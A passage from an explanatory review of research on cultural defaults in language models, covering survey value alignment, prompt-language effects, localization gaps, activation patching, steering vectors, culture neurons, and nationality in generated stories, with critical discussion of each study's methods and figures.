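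GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM judged every survey answer against each article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and of three regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three models classified it as one. Two of the researchers also classified 150 answers by hand, settling disagreements with an expert, and the models' judgments matched 91% of these classifications.

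| Model | Match with Western countries (tau) | Match with democracies (tau) | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian charter | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 0.30 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |
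| Qwen | 0.14 | 0.30 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. Their figures support this only in comparison with GPT-4. Under the Universal Declaration, Qwen violated rights at almost the same rate as GPT-3.5, the model that most closely matched Western countries, and at a lower rate than Llama-3. BLOOM had the highest rate under the Universal Declaration but a lower rate than GPT-3.5 under all three regional charters. The study covered only five models, and its judges made mistakes on about 9% of the checked answers, so differences this small can't establish a trade-off between cultural variety and human rights.

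The scoring has other weaknesses. GPT-4, which had the lowest rates, was also one of the judges, so it helped score its own answers. The judges also counted some answers as violations even though they didn't express an opinion. One survey question asks how often the authorities prevent opposition candidates from running in the respondent's country. The judges counted "fairly often" as a breach of political rights, although a person who gives that answer may be complaining about the practice.

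Other answers were more clearly objectionable, but both more and less WEIRD models gave them. GPT-3.5 and BLOOM, at opposite ends of the Western scale, both agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is. Llama-3 and BLOOM agreed that a man who can't father children isn't a real man.

BLOOM's results may also reflect a tendency to pick answers haphazardly. A model that often did this would resemble no population in particular, so it would look less WEIRD. It would also agree with more offensive statements than a model that consistently rejected them. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that a less WEIRD model's answers resemble those of some other population.

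### Developer, prompt language and thinking style

The original triad result is less well supported than the survey results. Atari and colleagues tested GPT in English, which left open whether it would answer more holistically in another language. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, reported that GPT's answers in Chinese were more holistic than its answers in English and put more emphasis on people's ties to others. They found the same tendencies in ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. This would mean that models behave somewhat like bilingual people who shift cultural outlook when they change languages. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, disputed the finding.

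*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested the influence of language and developer together. GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 were given the same tasks in English and in Chinese, with 100 runs for each combination of model and language. For drawing tasks, the study used an image generator from each company instead. ERNIE's answers should be more holistic than GPT-4o's if models take on their developers' culture, and both models' answers should be more holistic in Chinese if the prompt's language changes which culture they reflect.

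Neither prediction held consistently. One version of the triad task used items such as "seagull", "sky" and "dog". A higher score meant a stronger preference for pairs related by context, such as seagull and sky. GPT-4o averaged 8.10 and ERNIE 6.04, the reverse of what their countries of origin would suggest. The averages for the two languages were almost identical, at 7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English.

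The averages for the two languages are nearly tied because the models shifted in opposite directions. ERNIE scored 5.30 in Chinese and 6.78 in English. Since each combination of model and language had the same number of runs, the overall averages imply that GPT-4o scored about 8.90 in Chinese and 7.30 in English. On this task, GPT-4o therefore shifted in the direction that Lu and colleagues had reported for an older GPT model, but ERNIE shifted in the opposite direction from the one they had reported for it.

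The experiment does not directly refute Atari and colleagues' claim that GPT pairs items much as the Dutch and Finns do, because no people took the same set of items and GPT-4o's answers therefore can't be compared with those of human populations. But the result does make it risky to describe language models in general as analytic thinkers based on one GPT model in one language.

The other tests of thinking style gave equally mixed results. In one, models rated possible individual and group reasons for a coworker's lateness. Chinese prompts raised the ratings for group reasons and lowered those for individual reasons, as psychologists would expect from Chinese respondents, but the differences were small. East Asian respondents usually mention more of the background when describing a picture. On this task, ERNIE mentioned more objects than GPT-4o (an average of 12.3 against 8.7), but the two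 models' combined average was higher in English than in Chinese. In landscape drawings, OpenAI's image generator included more objects than Baidu's, and Chinese prompts led to more objects than English ones.

Hu and colleagues conclude that models have a "machine culture", meaning regularities that come from training and don't correspond to any human society. They attribute part of it to preference training, which rewards a cheerful, helpful manner. Their best example is a task in which the model rated how often it would ideally like to have various feelings. ERNIE gave calm, pleasant feelings an average rating of exactly 5.00, the top of the scale, in all 100 English runs, which is more uniform than any human sample would be.

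Hu and colleagues present better evidence that the models are inconsistent than for their explanation of why. They used one wording for each task, so a few of the reversals might disappear with a different prompt. They also relied on other models to score the pictures and longer texts, without having people check the scores. Because they tested only finished chatbots, not base models, they could not isolate the effect of preference training.

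Language seems to affect survey answers more consistently than it affects thinking style. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu gave 260 World Values Survey items to GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered more by language than by model, so two models asked in the same language tended to agree more than one model asked in two languages.

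Even when a model's answers change with the prompt language, they may not move closer to those of the people who speak it. In later work described in PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, Atari and colleagues surveyed 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language and prompted models in the same languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu. The models still underestimated how strongly people in the non-Western countries held their moral values.

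## 2024 to 2026: steering models by prompt, language and internal vector

Most chatbot users don't say where they live, so if they write in Turkish or Bengali, the language may be the only hint about their country. *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT models responded to that hint by asking them, in languages other than English, about concrete things such as holidays and songs, and about values and opinions. The models often gave answers that suited English-speaking countries, and GPT-4 did this more than the older text-davinci-003. Telling the model which culture to answer for reduced the problem considerably.

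Models may have shown cultural defaults because they lacked information about other cultures, or because they had it but didn't use it unless the prompt named a culture. Researchers tried to tell these explanations apart by asking the same questions under different conditions. Some changed the prompt, and others changed the model's internal activations as it wrote.

### The localization gap

Most pumpkins in Japan are green. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, and it answered "orange". When they asked, again in Japanese, what color a pumpkin is in Japan, it answered "green". The model had the local fact, but asking in Japanese wasn't enough to elicit it.

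To measure this more widely, they wrote nearly 12,000 questions with two possible answers, one American and one from France, Russia, Turkey or Bangladesh. A typical question asked which city the user probably lives in, Chicago or Istanbul. Others were about first names, food, drink and customs. The researchers varied the language of the question and whether it began with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", which gives four conditions:

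| | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Question in English | No cue | Country only |
| Question in Turkish | Language only | Language and country |

The localization gap compares two of these conditions:

gap = *P*(local answer | English question, country named) − *P*(local answer | translated question, no country named).

Across seven models, the gap was usually above 10 percentage points. It reached 68 points in Bengali for Aya 8B, a model built for use in many languages. Within a model family, larger models had smaller gaps. The gap was 22 points for the larger of two Google Gemma 2 models and 35 for the smaller, and 20 points for the larger of two Llama 3.1 models and 37 for the smaller. Putting a single word such as "baklava" or "lira" in front of the question greatly reduced the gap, so a prompt could get a local answer without naming the country.

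A large gap isn't always a fault, because some of these questions have no right answer unless the prompt specifies a country. A person writing in French may live in Dakar or Montreal. When the prompt gave no country, GPT-4o reasonably declined to answer 64% of the city questions and 32% of the name questions. The analysis included these refusals, so they may account for part of GPT-4o's gap.

The results are also weaker evidence of an American default than they first appear. Gemma 2 9B chose the American answer only about 60% of the time when it was asked in English with no country named, compared with 50% for guessing. In a later version with five options, it chose the American answer 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that English is too widely spoken to imply the United States. The test does show that models respond much more to a named country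 than to a language.

### Sameness and stereotypes

Naming the country makes a model's longer texts more alike. Veselovsky and colleagues wrote 24 prompts, including requests for a recipe for a local dish and a story about a boy and his kite, and had models answer each one 30 times. Software converted every text to a list of numbers and measured how similar the texts were, with higher scores for closer matches. When the country was named, average similarity rose for all five models in this test, from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B but only from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o. Some increase is unavoidable, since 30 stories that all mention Turkey have at least that in common.

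GPT-4o also compared pairs of Gemma 2 9B's texts and picked the one that relied more on stereotypes. Naming Turkey raised the stereotype score in Turkish from 0.003 to 0.222, and naming the United States raised it in English from 0.008 to 0.403. The scores were unsurprisingly near zero when no country was named, because a story that doesn't mention a culture can hardly stereotype it. A fairer test would compare naming a country with another method that also makes the text local, and the researchers found one by examining the model's internals.

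### Activation patching

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Gemma 2 9B has 42. After each layer, every token has an activation, a list of several thousand numbers that the next layer updates. The model predicts the next token from the final activation of the last one. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another to find out what information it carries. Veselovsky and colleagues used it as follows:

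1. They chose a target prompt that led to a non-local answer, such as an English question about a common name "here" with the options (1) George and (2) Sergey.
2. They wrote a source prompt that hinted at the culture. In one test it was the same question in Russian. In another, both prompts were in the local language and only the source named the country. The source's options had letters, A and B, instead of numbers.
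3. They ran the source prompt and saved the activation of its last token after every layer.
4. They ran the target prompt, but after one chosen layer they replaced its last token's activation with the saved one. The remaining layers then ran as usual.
5. They recorded the probabilities of "1", "2" and the source's letter, and repeated the process for each layer.

The letters help distinguish whether the patch copied the source's answer or only its culture. If the model outputs "B", the patch has carried over the finished answer. If it outputs "2", the model is still answering the target prompt, but for Russia.

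Patches in early layers changed little, because later layers overwrote them with information from the target prompt. Patches in late layers made the model output the source prompt's letter. Patches from about layer 23 to layer 30 sharply raised the probability of the local answer to the target prompt. The same layers mattered whether the source prompt named the country or only used its language, but the rise was smaller with language alone. This suggests that language and country names work through the same part of the model and that language is the weaker signal.

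### Steering vectors

If certain activations carry a culture, adding the right numbers to them should make answers local without any change to the prompt. Veselovsky and colleagues computed a steering vector for each country from the last token's activations in one layer:

*v* = (mean activation with the country named) − (mean activation without it).

While the model writes, the software changes each new token's activation *h* to

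*h*′ = *h* + *αv*,

where *α* sets the strength. Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (3, 5) with Turkey named and (2, 1) without. The vector would be (1, 4), and at a strength of 2 the software would add (2, 8) to every new activation. A negative strength pushes the other way, and subtracting the vectors did make answers more American.

The researchers made one vector from English prompts, one from prompts in the local language, and one from only the questions about names. The table shows the share of Gemma 2 9B's answers that were local.

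| Questions | No country named | English vector | Local-language vector | Names-only vector | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 43% | 69% | 80% | 67% | 100% |
| Names | 61% | 72% | 74% | 75% | 91% |
| Food, customs and laws, written by OpenAI's o1 | 56% | 62% | 61% | 64% | 79% |
| CulturalBench, an existing test | 75% | 78% | 77% | 77% | 86% |

The vector from name questions also worked on the other kinds of question, so it contains more than a preference for certain names. But the large gains were on cities and names, and a model can answer the city questions perfectly if it recognizes which country a city is in, such as Istanbul in Turkey. On customs and everyday life, the vectors recovered much less of the gain from naming the country. The researchers also reported the layer and strength that worked best for each country, which makes the vectors look somewhat more effective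 than they are.

The two-option questions had another weakness. One option was always American, so a vector that encoded only "not American" would score well for the other four countries. The researchers therefore repeated the test with five options, one from each country, and asked the questions in each country's language.

| Country | No country named | Country's own vector | Average of the other countries' vectors | Country named |
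|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 42% | 72% | 54% | 86% |
| France | 23% | 31% | 29% | 86% |
| Russia | 29% | 54% | 57% | 91% |
| Turkey | 29% | 53% | 44% | 84% |
| United States | 22% | 60% | 37% | 85% |

Steering still helped, so the vectors don't just encode "not American", but for France it recovered only about an eighth of the difference that naming the country made. The averaged vector for Russia contained nothing from the Russian prompts, yet it worked slightly better than Russia's own. The information about Russia must have come from the language of the question, and the vector apparently strengthened that language's influence. The researchers call this preliminary evidence for a universal vector that would make answers fit the language the user writes in.

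In longer texts, steering with the vectors kept more variety than naming the country did. For Turkish, the similarity score was 0.396 with no cue, 0.411 with steering and 0.434 with Turkey named. No people from these cultures read the texts, but GPT-4o judged the steered ones less stereotypical than the named-country ones in every language except French, and more faithful to the culture in every language except Turkish.

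Some sample texts suggest that a vector can represent a region instead of a single country. With the Turkish vector, a request in English for a traditional dance produced the dabke, described in the text as Levantine, and a request for a local recipe produced a Syrian dip. The vector for Bangladesh produced a classical dance from Tamil Nadu in southern India. These are single examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

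Language vectors have much less effect than culture vectors. Veselovsky and colleagues made a language vector by subtracting activations for English questions from those for their translations, and steering with it raised local answers by only about 7 points on average. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026), an entry in a competition on cultural knowledge, reports gains of at most 1.5 points from language vectors and losses in some configurations. In *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025), a vector for local culture worked best in deeper layers, where it was nearly perpendicular to a vector for transferring knowledge from English, so a model could in principle give more local answers without losing what it learned from English text.

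The language of a prompt can't distinguish between countries that share that language. *YaPO* (2026) covers fifteen cultural contexts, including some with a common language, and again reports a substantial localization gap. It narrowed the gap with steering vectors optimized through training rather than computed as simple averages.

### Country profiles made of features

A simple steering vector includes everything that differs between two sets of prompts, and it's hard to tell what it contains. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) broke activations down with sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express an activation as a few active "features", many of which have a recognizable meaning. One feature for olives and olive oil was active for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey.

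The researchers ran 4,334 statements about 22 countries through each model and kept the features that were most informative about which country a statement described. They averaged these features over each country's statements to get its profile. To steer a model toward Thailand, for example, they subtracted the average profile of the other countries from Thailand's and converted the difference back into a vector.

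They also used the profiles to measure a default, by assigning each text that Gemma 2 9B wrote without a cultural cue to the closest of the 22 profiles. The United States was closest for 33.1% of texts and the United Kingdom for 26.9%. These figures are not the share of stories set in each country. The method assigns every text to a country, even if the text has no cultural content, so it can't produce a silence rate. The result also depends on the list of countries, which has separate entries for the United Kingdom, England and Scotland but none for Brazil, Indonesia or Nigeria.

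Khanuja and colleagues then calculated how unevenly the texts were spread over the 22 countries, with 0 meaning equal shares. The index was 0.333 with no cue, 0.115 with the country named, 0.051 with steering and 0.045 with both. They describe the decline as debiasing, but the last three figures pool texts aimed at each of the 22 countries in turn, so a model that followed every cue perfectly would score 0 whatever its default was. Those three figures therefore reflect how well each method hits its targets. Even with the country named, 19.8% of the texts were closest to the United States and 15.5% to the United Kingdom, when perfect targeting would give each about 4.5%. Steering also had an advantage on this measure, because the researchers used the same profiles to steer the texts and to classify them.

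Better evidence comes from two language models that compared pairs of texts. They judged the steered text more faithful to the culture in 48% of comparisons, and the text produced by naming the country more faithful in 24%. For the rarity of the cultural details, the figures were 53% and 17%. The choice of *α* probably inflated these margins, because the researchers used the lowest strength at which steering scored above naming the country. Still, the rarer details must have come from the model, which suggests that an ordinary prompt leaves much of the model's cultural knowledge unused.

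The results varied widely by country. Steering toward Thailand won 19 of 25 comparisons on faithfulness and lost 3, while steering toward Egypt won 5 and lost 11. Adding the vector to a prompt that named Egypt beat naming Egypt alone by 13 to 5. The researchers suggest that the vector contained relevant knowledge but didn't identify Egypt clearly enough by itself.

### Ten models and eleven countries

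Survey questions let researchers compare models' answers with those of real people instead of relying on a judge's opinion. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, put 63 questions to ten models in 11 languages and collected 332,640 answers. They took 39 questions from the World Values Survey and 24 from Geert Hofstede's survey, which scores countries on six dimensions such as individualism. Each language stood for one country, except that Arabic stood for Egypt in one survey and a group of Arab countries in the other.

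The models included versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. Some early prompts specified no perspective, and models given these prompts switched between answering as people and as machines. GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure as very important and sometimes as not at all important, because an AI doesn't need any. The researchers left these answers out of the main analysis and used prompts that asked for the perspective of "a human" or, for example, a Turkish person.

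Changing the language altered the answers about as much as naming a culture did, but the two methods differed in whether the changes matched the differences between real populations. For each question, the researchers correlated the models' answers for the 11 countries with the average answers of people there.

| Prompt | Hofstede dimensions | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, "a human" | 0.10 | 0.23 |
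| Local language, culture named | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| English, culture named | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Changing only the language therefore shifted the answers mostly in ways unrelated to human differences. On this measure, naming a culture and also using its local language produced a worse match than naming the culture alone.

A model could rank the countries correctly on every question and still give answers for all of them that are too close to those of Germans. To check for this, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn compared whole sets of answers to 23 World Values Survey questions. Under all three kinds of prompt, the models' answers were closest on average to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. When prompts in English asked for the perspective of an Indian person, the answers correlated at 0.20 with those of Indians, but at 0.67 with those of Germans and 0.72 with those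 of Americans. Japanese people's own answers to these questions resemble those of people in the other three countries, which helps explain Japan's place in the group.

Asking for an Arab perspective moved the models furthest from this group, but their answers still matched Iranians (0.67) and Turks (0.62) better than Egyptians (0.48). The dances and recipes generated with the Turkish vector similarly mixed cultures from the same region.

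Naming a culture also worked better for well-known differences than for others. When English prompts asked for an Arab perspective, the models rated the importance of religion at 1.08, where 1 means "very important", and Egyptians averaged 1.03. But when the models chose up to five qualities that children should learn at home, only 31% of their answers for Egypt included religious faith, compared with 82% of Egyptians' answers. The 31% includes prompts that used Arabic without naming a culture, which probably lowers it. List order may also lower it, since faith was near the end of a list of 11 and the models rarely picked thrift or obedience, which were also near the end. Still, the gap is wide, and Iran and Turkey show the same pattern. For China, good manners appeared in 84% of people's answers and 26% of the models' answers. The models picked tolerance for almost every country.

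When the models did adopt a culture, they sometimes exaggerated it. Llama began several answers from a Russian perspective with "Comrade". In an answer Gemini wrote as a Dutch person, the speaker wanted to lead bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories.

### Value personas

These were models from 2023 and 2024, but newer ones have similar problems. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, from May 2026, tested twelve models, including versions of GPT 5.4, Gemini 3 and Gemma 4. When asked to answer as the average person from a given country, Gemma 4 31B gave answers that moved toward that country on the cultural map but consistently stopped short. Tao and colleagues had found that GPT-4o overshot when they asked it to answer as a Finn, so the direction of the error may depend on the model and the country. Naming a country also left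 the answers much less varied than those of real people.

The researchers replaced the country label with value personas, which were short descriptions of real respondents' values based on their answers to the cultural map questions in that country's survey. The model then answered other survey questions as each of these people, and the researchers averaged the results. This reduced the error for most combinations of model and country, with the largest gains in places like Ghana. Adding the person's nationality to a persona made little difference. The models could therefore give plausible answers when told a person's values, but they did not reliably infer Ghanaians' values from the country's name.

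The personas' answers still varied too little, so the researchers also adjusted the probabilities. Raising the temperature *T* spreads the answers out, but it tends to pull their average toward the middle of the scale. They added a correction to keep the average fixed:

*q*ₖ ∝ *p*ₖ^(1/*T*) · exp(*βr*ₖ).

Here *p*ₖ is the model's original probability for option *k*, *r*ₖ is the option's number on the scale, and *q*ₖ is the new probability. The software sets *β* so that the average stays the same. Suppose a model gives the five options probabilities of 5%, 90%, 3%, 1% and 1%, for an average of 2.03. A temperature of 2 alone would move the average to 2.29. With the correction, the average stays at 2.03 and the second option's probability falls from 90% to about 64%.

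This brought the spread of answers much closer to the spread among people. But the variety comes from survey data the researchers supplied, so the method can simulate a population but is not evidence of what the model does unprompted.

Steering vectors can target values in a similar way. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) describes vectors built from pairs of responses to the same dilemma, one from each end of a cultural scale. The pairs mention no country, which keeps the model's stereotype of a country out of the vector. A single vector may still be too simple to represent a whole culture. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) compares its own method with a single fixed vector per country, and suggests that such a vector is a poor match for a target with six separate attributes.

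### Neurons for cultural knowledge

Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for the individual neurons behind answers about culture. A neuron here is a single number that the model computes inside a layer. The researchers gave each neuron a score,

score = (the neuron's value) × (how fast the probability of the correct answer changes with that value),

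which estimates how much the probability would drop if the neuron were set to zero. They computed the scores on questions about everyday life in 16 countries. To exclude neurons that only help with the format of a test, they subtracted scores for the same answer options without the question. They also removed neurons that react to country names in simple reading exercises.

Switching off the remaining neurons, less than 1% of the total, lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy on new cultural questions from 66% to 36%, when guessing would give 25%. Switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 65%. Scores on general language tests usually fell less, although Llama 3.1 8B also dropped from 77% to 52% on common-sense questions. Accuracy in predicting survey answers changed much less than accuracy on factual questions, and in two of the six models it improved slightly. The neurons therefore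 seem to matter more for facts about a culture than for its values.

The highest-scoring neuron in Gemma 3 12B contributed positively to only 29% of questions, spread over many topics and countries. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that these neurons store pieces of knowledge rather than act as a switch that makes the model answer for a particular culture, since such a switch should contribute to most questions. Related cultures shared some of the neurons. Switching off the neurons for Mexico hurt answers about Mexico most, followed by answers about Spain.

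Most of the neurons were in early and middle layers, whereas patching had pointed to layers 23 to 30 of a different model. Both results can be true if a model retrieves cultural facts in early layers and passes them to the last token in later ones, though neither study tested this. Because every question about everyday life named a country, the experiment shows what a model needs to answer a question about a named country such as Iran, but not why it sets a story in Ohio when the prompt names no place.

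The researchers also found that cultural knowledge is easy to damage. They trained Gemma 3 12B further on two ordinary English language tests, changing only about a tenth of the model. Its cultural scores fell when that tenth contained many culture neurons and hardly changed when it contained none.

### Whether steering changes the default

When steering makes answers local, the model must already have had much of the information it needed, since a vector made from questions about names can't supply a recipe. But steering adds a cue to the open prompt, so a steering experiment measures *P*(country | open prompt + cue) rather than the default, *P*(country | open prompt). Success under steering therefore doesn't show that the default has changed. Neither a prompt nor a vector alters the weights the model learned in training, so the original probabilities return exactly if the user starts a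 new conversation without the cue or the developer removes the vector.

A failure to steer a model is harder to interpret than a success. The Egypt vector worked less well than a prompt that named Egypt, but the two together worked better than the prompt alone, so the vector's earlier failure didn't mean that the model knew nothing about Egypt. How much knowledge a success demonstrates also depends on the task, since choosing Istanbul over Chicago takes much less knowledge than writing a convincing story about a family in Istanbul. The next section covers how stories change when the prompt names a nationality.

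A company could add a permanent cue to its product, either in hidden instructions or as a vector. Its users would then get a different default from the same underlying model. But the company would have to choose a country, and a permanent Turkish vector would suit users in Peru no better than the old default did. Veselovsky and colleagues' averaged vector avoids that choice by relying on the user's language, but it closed only part of the gap and can't distinguish between countries that share a language.

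To test whether a model's default itself can be changed, researchers must change the weights and then count the model's answers to open prompts with every cue removed. None of these steering experiments did that. The evidence on retraining comes from work published in April 2026.

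## 2025 to 2026: what changes in a story when a nationality is named

A prompt for "a Norwegian story" specifies the nationality but leaves the model to choose nearly everything else, including the hero, the problem and the ending. Those choices could depend on the country, or the model could tell much the same story for every country and change the names. In 2025 and 2026, several teams examined this in well over a million generated stories, most of them from models that were already old or small at the time.

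### The festival plot

Rettberg and Wigers sent gpt-4o-mini prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". In early tests without the word "potential", the model often summarized existing novels. In later tests without it, the model usually wrote in the local language, but the researchers wanted stories in English.

In a typical American story, a woman leaves a stressful city life and returns to her small hometown. A childhood friend or an elderly neighbor tells her about a threat, such as a drought or a developer who wants to demolish the old buildings. She organizes a community event, the town revives, and she decides to stay. In a typical Norwegian story, a young woman in a village by a fjord walks into the forest and meets a guardian spirit, who warns her that people and nature are out of balance. She often restores the balance by bringing the village together. In one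 Ghanaian story, young people absorbed in their smartphones have forgotten the old traditions, and the protagonist revives them by holding a festival and teaching everyone to dance. Some Indian protagonists want to leave their village for an education, but many come back.

The details vary much more than the plot. American stories have small towns, trains and no supernatural beings, and 23 of the 50 titles begin with "The Last Train". Twenty of the 50 Norwegian stories are titled "The Whispering Pines". Some of the local details are wrong. Freya, a common name for the Norwegian heroines, is very rare in Norway today, and deep pine forests don't usually grow beside fjords.

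The kind of conflict also varied by nationality, which is a bigger change than a new name or tree. In one Palestinian story, an army patrol interrupts an olive harvest and soldiers attack a group of young men. The village responds with marches, tree planting and a festival, but the soldiers return and the struggle is unresolved at the end. In the Israeli stories, war stays in the background. The opponent is more likely to be a developer or a group of unnamed masked people, and the hero often overcomes local hostility through a friendship with an Arab neighbor. Rettberg and Wigers suspect that OpenAI's filtering of training data and its later safety training both made these stories blander, but they could not test this.

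The study did not count how many of the 11,800 stories follow the festival plot. Rettberg closely read the American, Norwegian, Palestinian and Israeli stories and sampled those of many other countries, and found that the content began to repeat after about ten stories per country. The evidence is therefore good for those four nationalities and weaker for the other 232.

The study also had no matching set of stories written by people. Rettberg and Wigers point out that the best-known Norwegian folktales have almost the opposite plot, in which a young man called Askeladden leaves home, outwits his opponents and wins a princess and half a kingdom. But folktales may not resemble the stories Norwegians write now. The American plot has a closer human parallel in Hallmark Channel romances. The New York Times analyzed 424 of them and found that in 40% the heroine returns to the small town where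 she grew up.

The prompt may have encouraged the theme of heritage, since a request for "a Norwegian story" could be read as a request for a story about being Norwegian. Rettberg and Wigers raise this possibility, and the 50 stories in their public dataset that were generated without a nationality could help test it. If those stories also end with festivals, the nationality in the prompt can't be the whole explanation. The article doesn't describe these 50 stories or compare them with the others, so it establishes a typical plot for gpt-4o-mini's national stories but doesn't show whether the model uses the same plot when the prompt names no country.

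### Two ways to localize a story

Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026) named two kinds of localization in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*. In templated localization, a writer or model puts local names, foods and places into a story that is otherwise the same for every culture. In holistic localization, the plot, values and themes change as well.

Their example is a story about honesty for an American or an Indian child. In the templated version, a boy buys a snack after sports practice, notices he was given too much change and goes back to return it. The American boy is Mark, who plays baseball in Chicago and pays in dollars for a sandwich, while the Indian boy is Biren, who plays cricket in Bangalore and pays in rupees for a samosa. The two stories differ only in eight such pairs of words.

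In the holistic version, Mark still returns extra change, but at a bagel shop in Pittsburgh. Biren is now a driver in Mumbai, tired after a short ride that took 45 minutes in traffic. He is almost home when he finds a passenger's bag in the back, and he turns around to return it. The two stories would differ even with the names and places removed.

Even here, both heroes still go back to return something that isn't theirs. The prompt specified a story about honesty, which fixed the moral. A more thorough localization might change what honesty requires, for example by making it conflict with loyalty to a relative.

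### Masking the cultural markers

Bhatt and colleagues asked five models for children's stories on 125 topics for 193 nationalities, to find out which kind of localization the models use. They took many of the topics from surveys of values, including the World Values Survey, because they expected cultures to differ on them. Each model wrote five stories for every combination of topic and nationality, or 120,625 stories in total.

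1. The researchers scored how strongly every word *w* was associated with each nationality *c*:

   association = log [*P*(*w*, *c*) / (*P*(*w*) · *P*(*c*))] / −log *P*(*w*, *c*).

*P*(*w*, *c*) is the probability that a word picked at random from all the stories is *w* and comes from a story for nationality *c*. A word that is equally common in every country's stories scores 0, and the maximum is 1. The researchers trained a classifier to read a story and guess which of the 193 nationalities the prompt named. They then masked the highest-scoring words for each nationality, starting with the top 1% and continuing until the classifier did no better than chance. Finally, they measured how similar the remaining texts were for stories on the same topic.

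As an example of the first step, suppose that "samosa" is one word in every 10,000 and that half of its uses are in Indian stories. If every nationality has the same amount of text, Indian stories make up 1/193 of the total. "Samosa" is then about 96 times as common in Indian stories as in the stories overall, and its score is 0.46.

On complete stories by GPT-4o mini, the classifier scored 0.968 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random guessing would score 0.005. Masking the top 11% of words reduced its score to chance, while masking random words lowered it more slowly. Across the five models, the researchers had to mask 9% to 17% of the vocabulary to bring the score down to chance.

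They then looked for repeated wording. A phrase introducing a young boy by name appeared in stories for all 193 nationalities, with Timmy in the American version and Arjun in the Indian one. The hero became a role model in stories for 192 nationalities. To measure overall repetition, they listed every sequence of four consecutive words in either of two stories and calculated the share that appeared in both.

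| Model | Vocabulary masked | Different nationalities, before masking | Different nationalities, after masking | Same nationality, after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 3.0% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 2.2% | 2.8% | 3.8% |

Masking increased the similarity between stories for different nationalities more than masking an equal number of random words did. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the models mostly insert markers into a shared template.

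The overlaps are small, however. After masking, two GPT-4o mini stories on the same topic for different countries shared only about 2% of their four-word sequences, so the template isn't a fixed text like the one about Mark and Biren. Comparing the last two columns is more informative. Depending on the model, two stories for different nationalities overlapped 71% to 89% as much as two stories for the same nationality. With the markers masked, naming another country changed the wording only slightly more than running the same prompt again.

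The 9% to 17% figure also needs care because it is a percentage of distinct words, not of running text. Each model wrote 625 stories per nationality. If those stories used 10,000 distinct words, 11% would be 1,100 words, enough to include far more than names and foods. If "grandmother" or "harvest" were unusually common in one country's stories, masking could remove it, along with some of the evidence that the plot was different.

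The classifier's failure doesn't prove that the masked stories had lost every trace of nationality. Bhatt and colleagues trained it on complete stories, in which a name like Haruto reveals the nationality, and didn't train a new one on masked stories. Their similarity figures suggest that some trace remained, as they acknowledge, since stories for the same nationality were still more alike than stories for different ones.

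A more basic limit is that the method compares words, whereas holistic localization is about plot and values. Two stories in which a festival saves a village could share almost no four-word sequences, while stories with different plots could share many stock phrases. The results fit well with the recurring plot that Rettberg and Wigers found by reading, but they don't independently confirm it.

All the stories were in English, so they can't show whether a story in Hindi for an Indian child would differ more. They were also all children's stories, a genre with many stock openings and happy endings. The newest of the five models came out in 2025.

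Bhatt and colleagues also compared the markers with a list of national stereotypes that people had rated for offensiveness. For 19 countries, mostly in Africa and West Asia, the stereotypes among GPT-4o mini's markers were offensive on average. These averages may depend on very few words. The ten highest are all multiples of one third, as they would be if each came from a single word rated by three people.

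### Heritage, religion and class in bedtime stories

*Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) looked for changes in theme, which can occur even when a story's plot stays the same. The prompts named the parent's background instead of asking for a national story. One example was "I am a Christian father. Write a bedtime story for my child." Other prompts named one of 28 nationalities or six ethnic groups. GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral wrote 5,531 stories in total.

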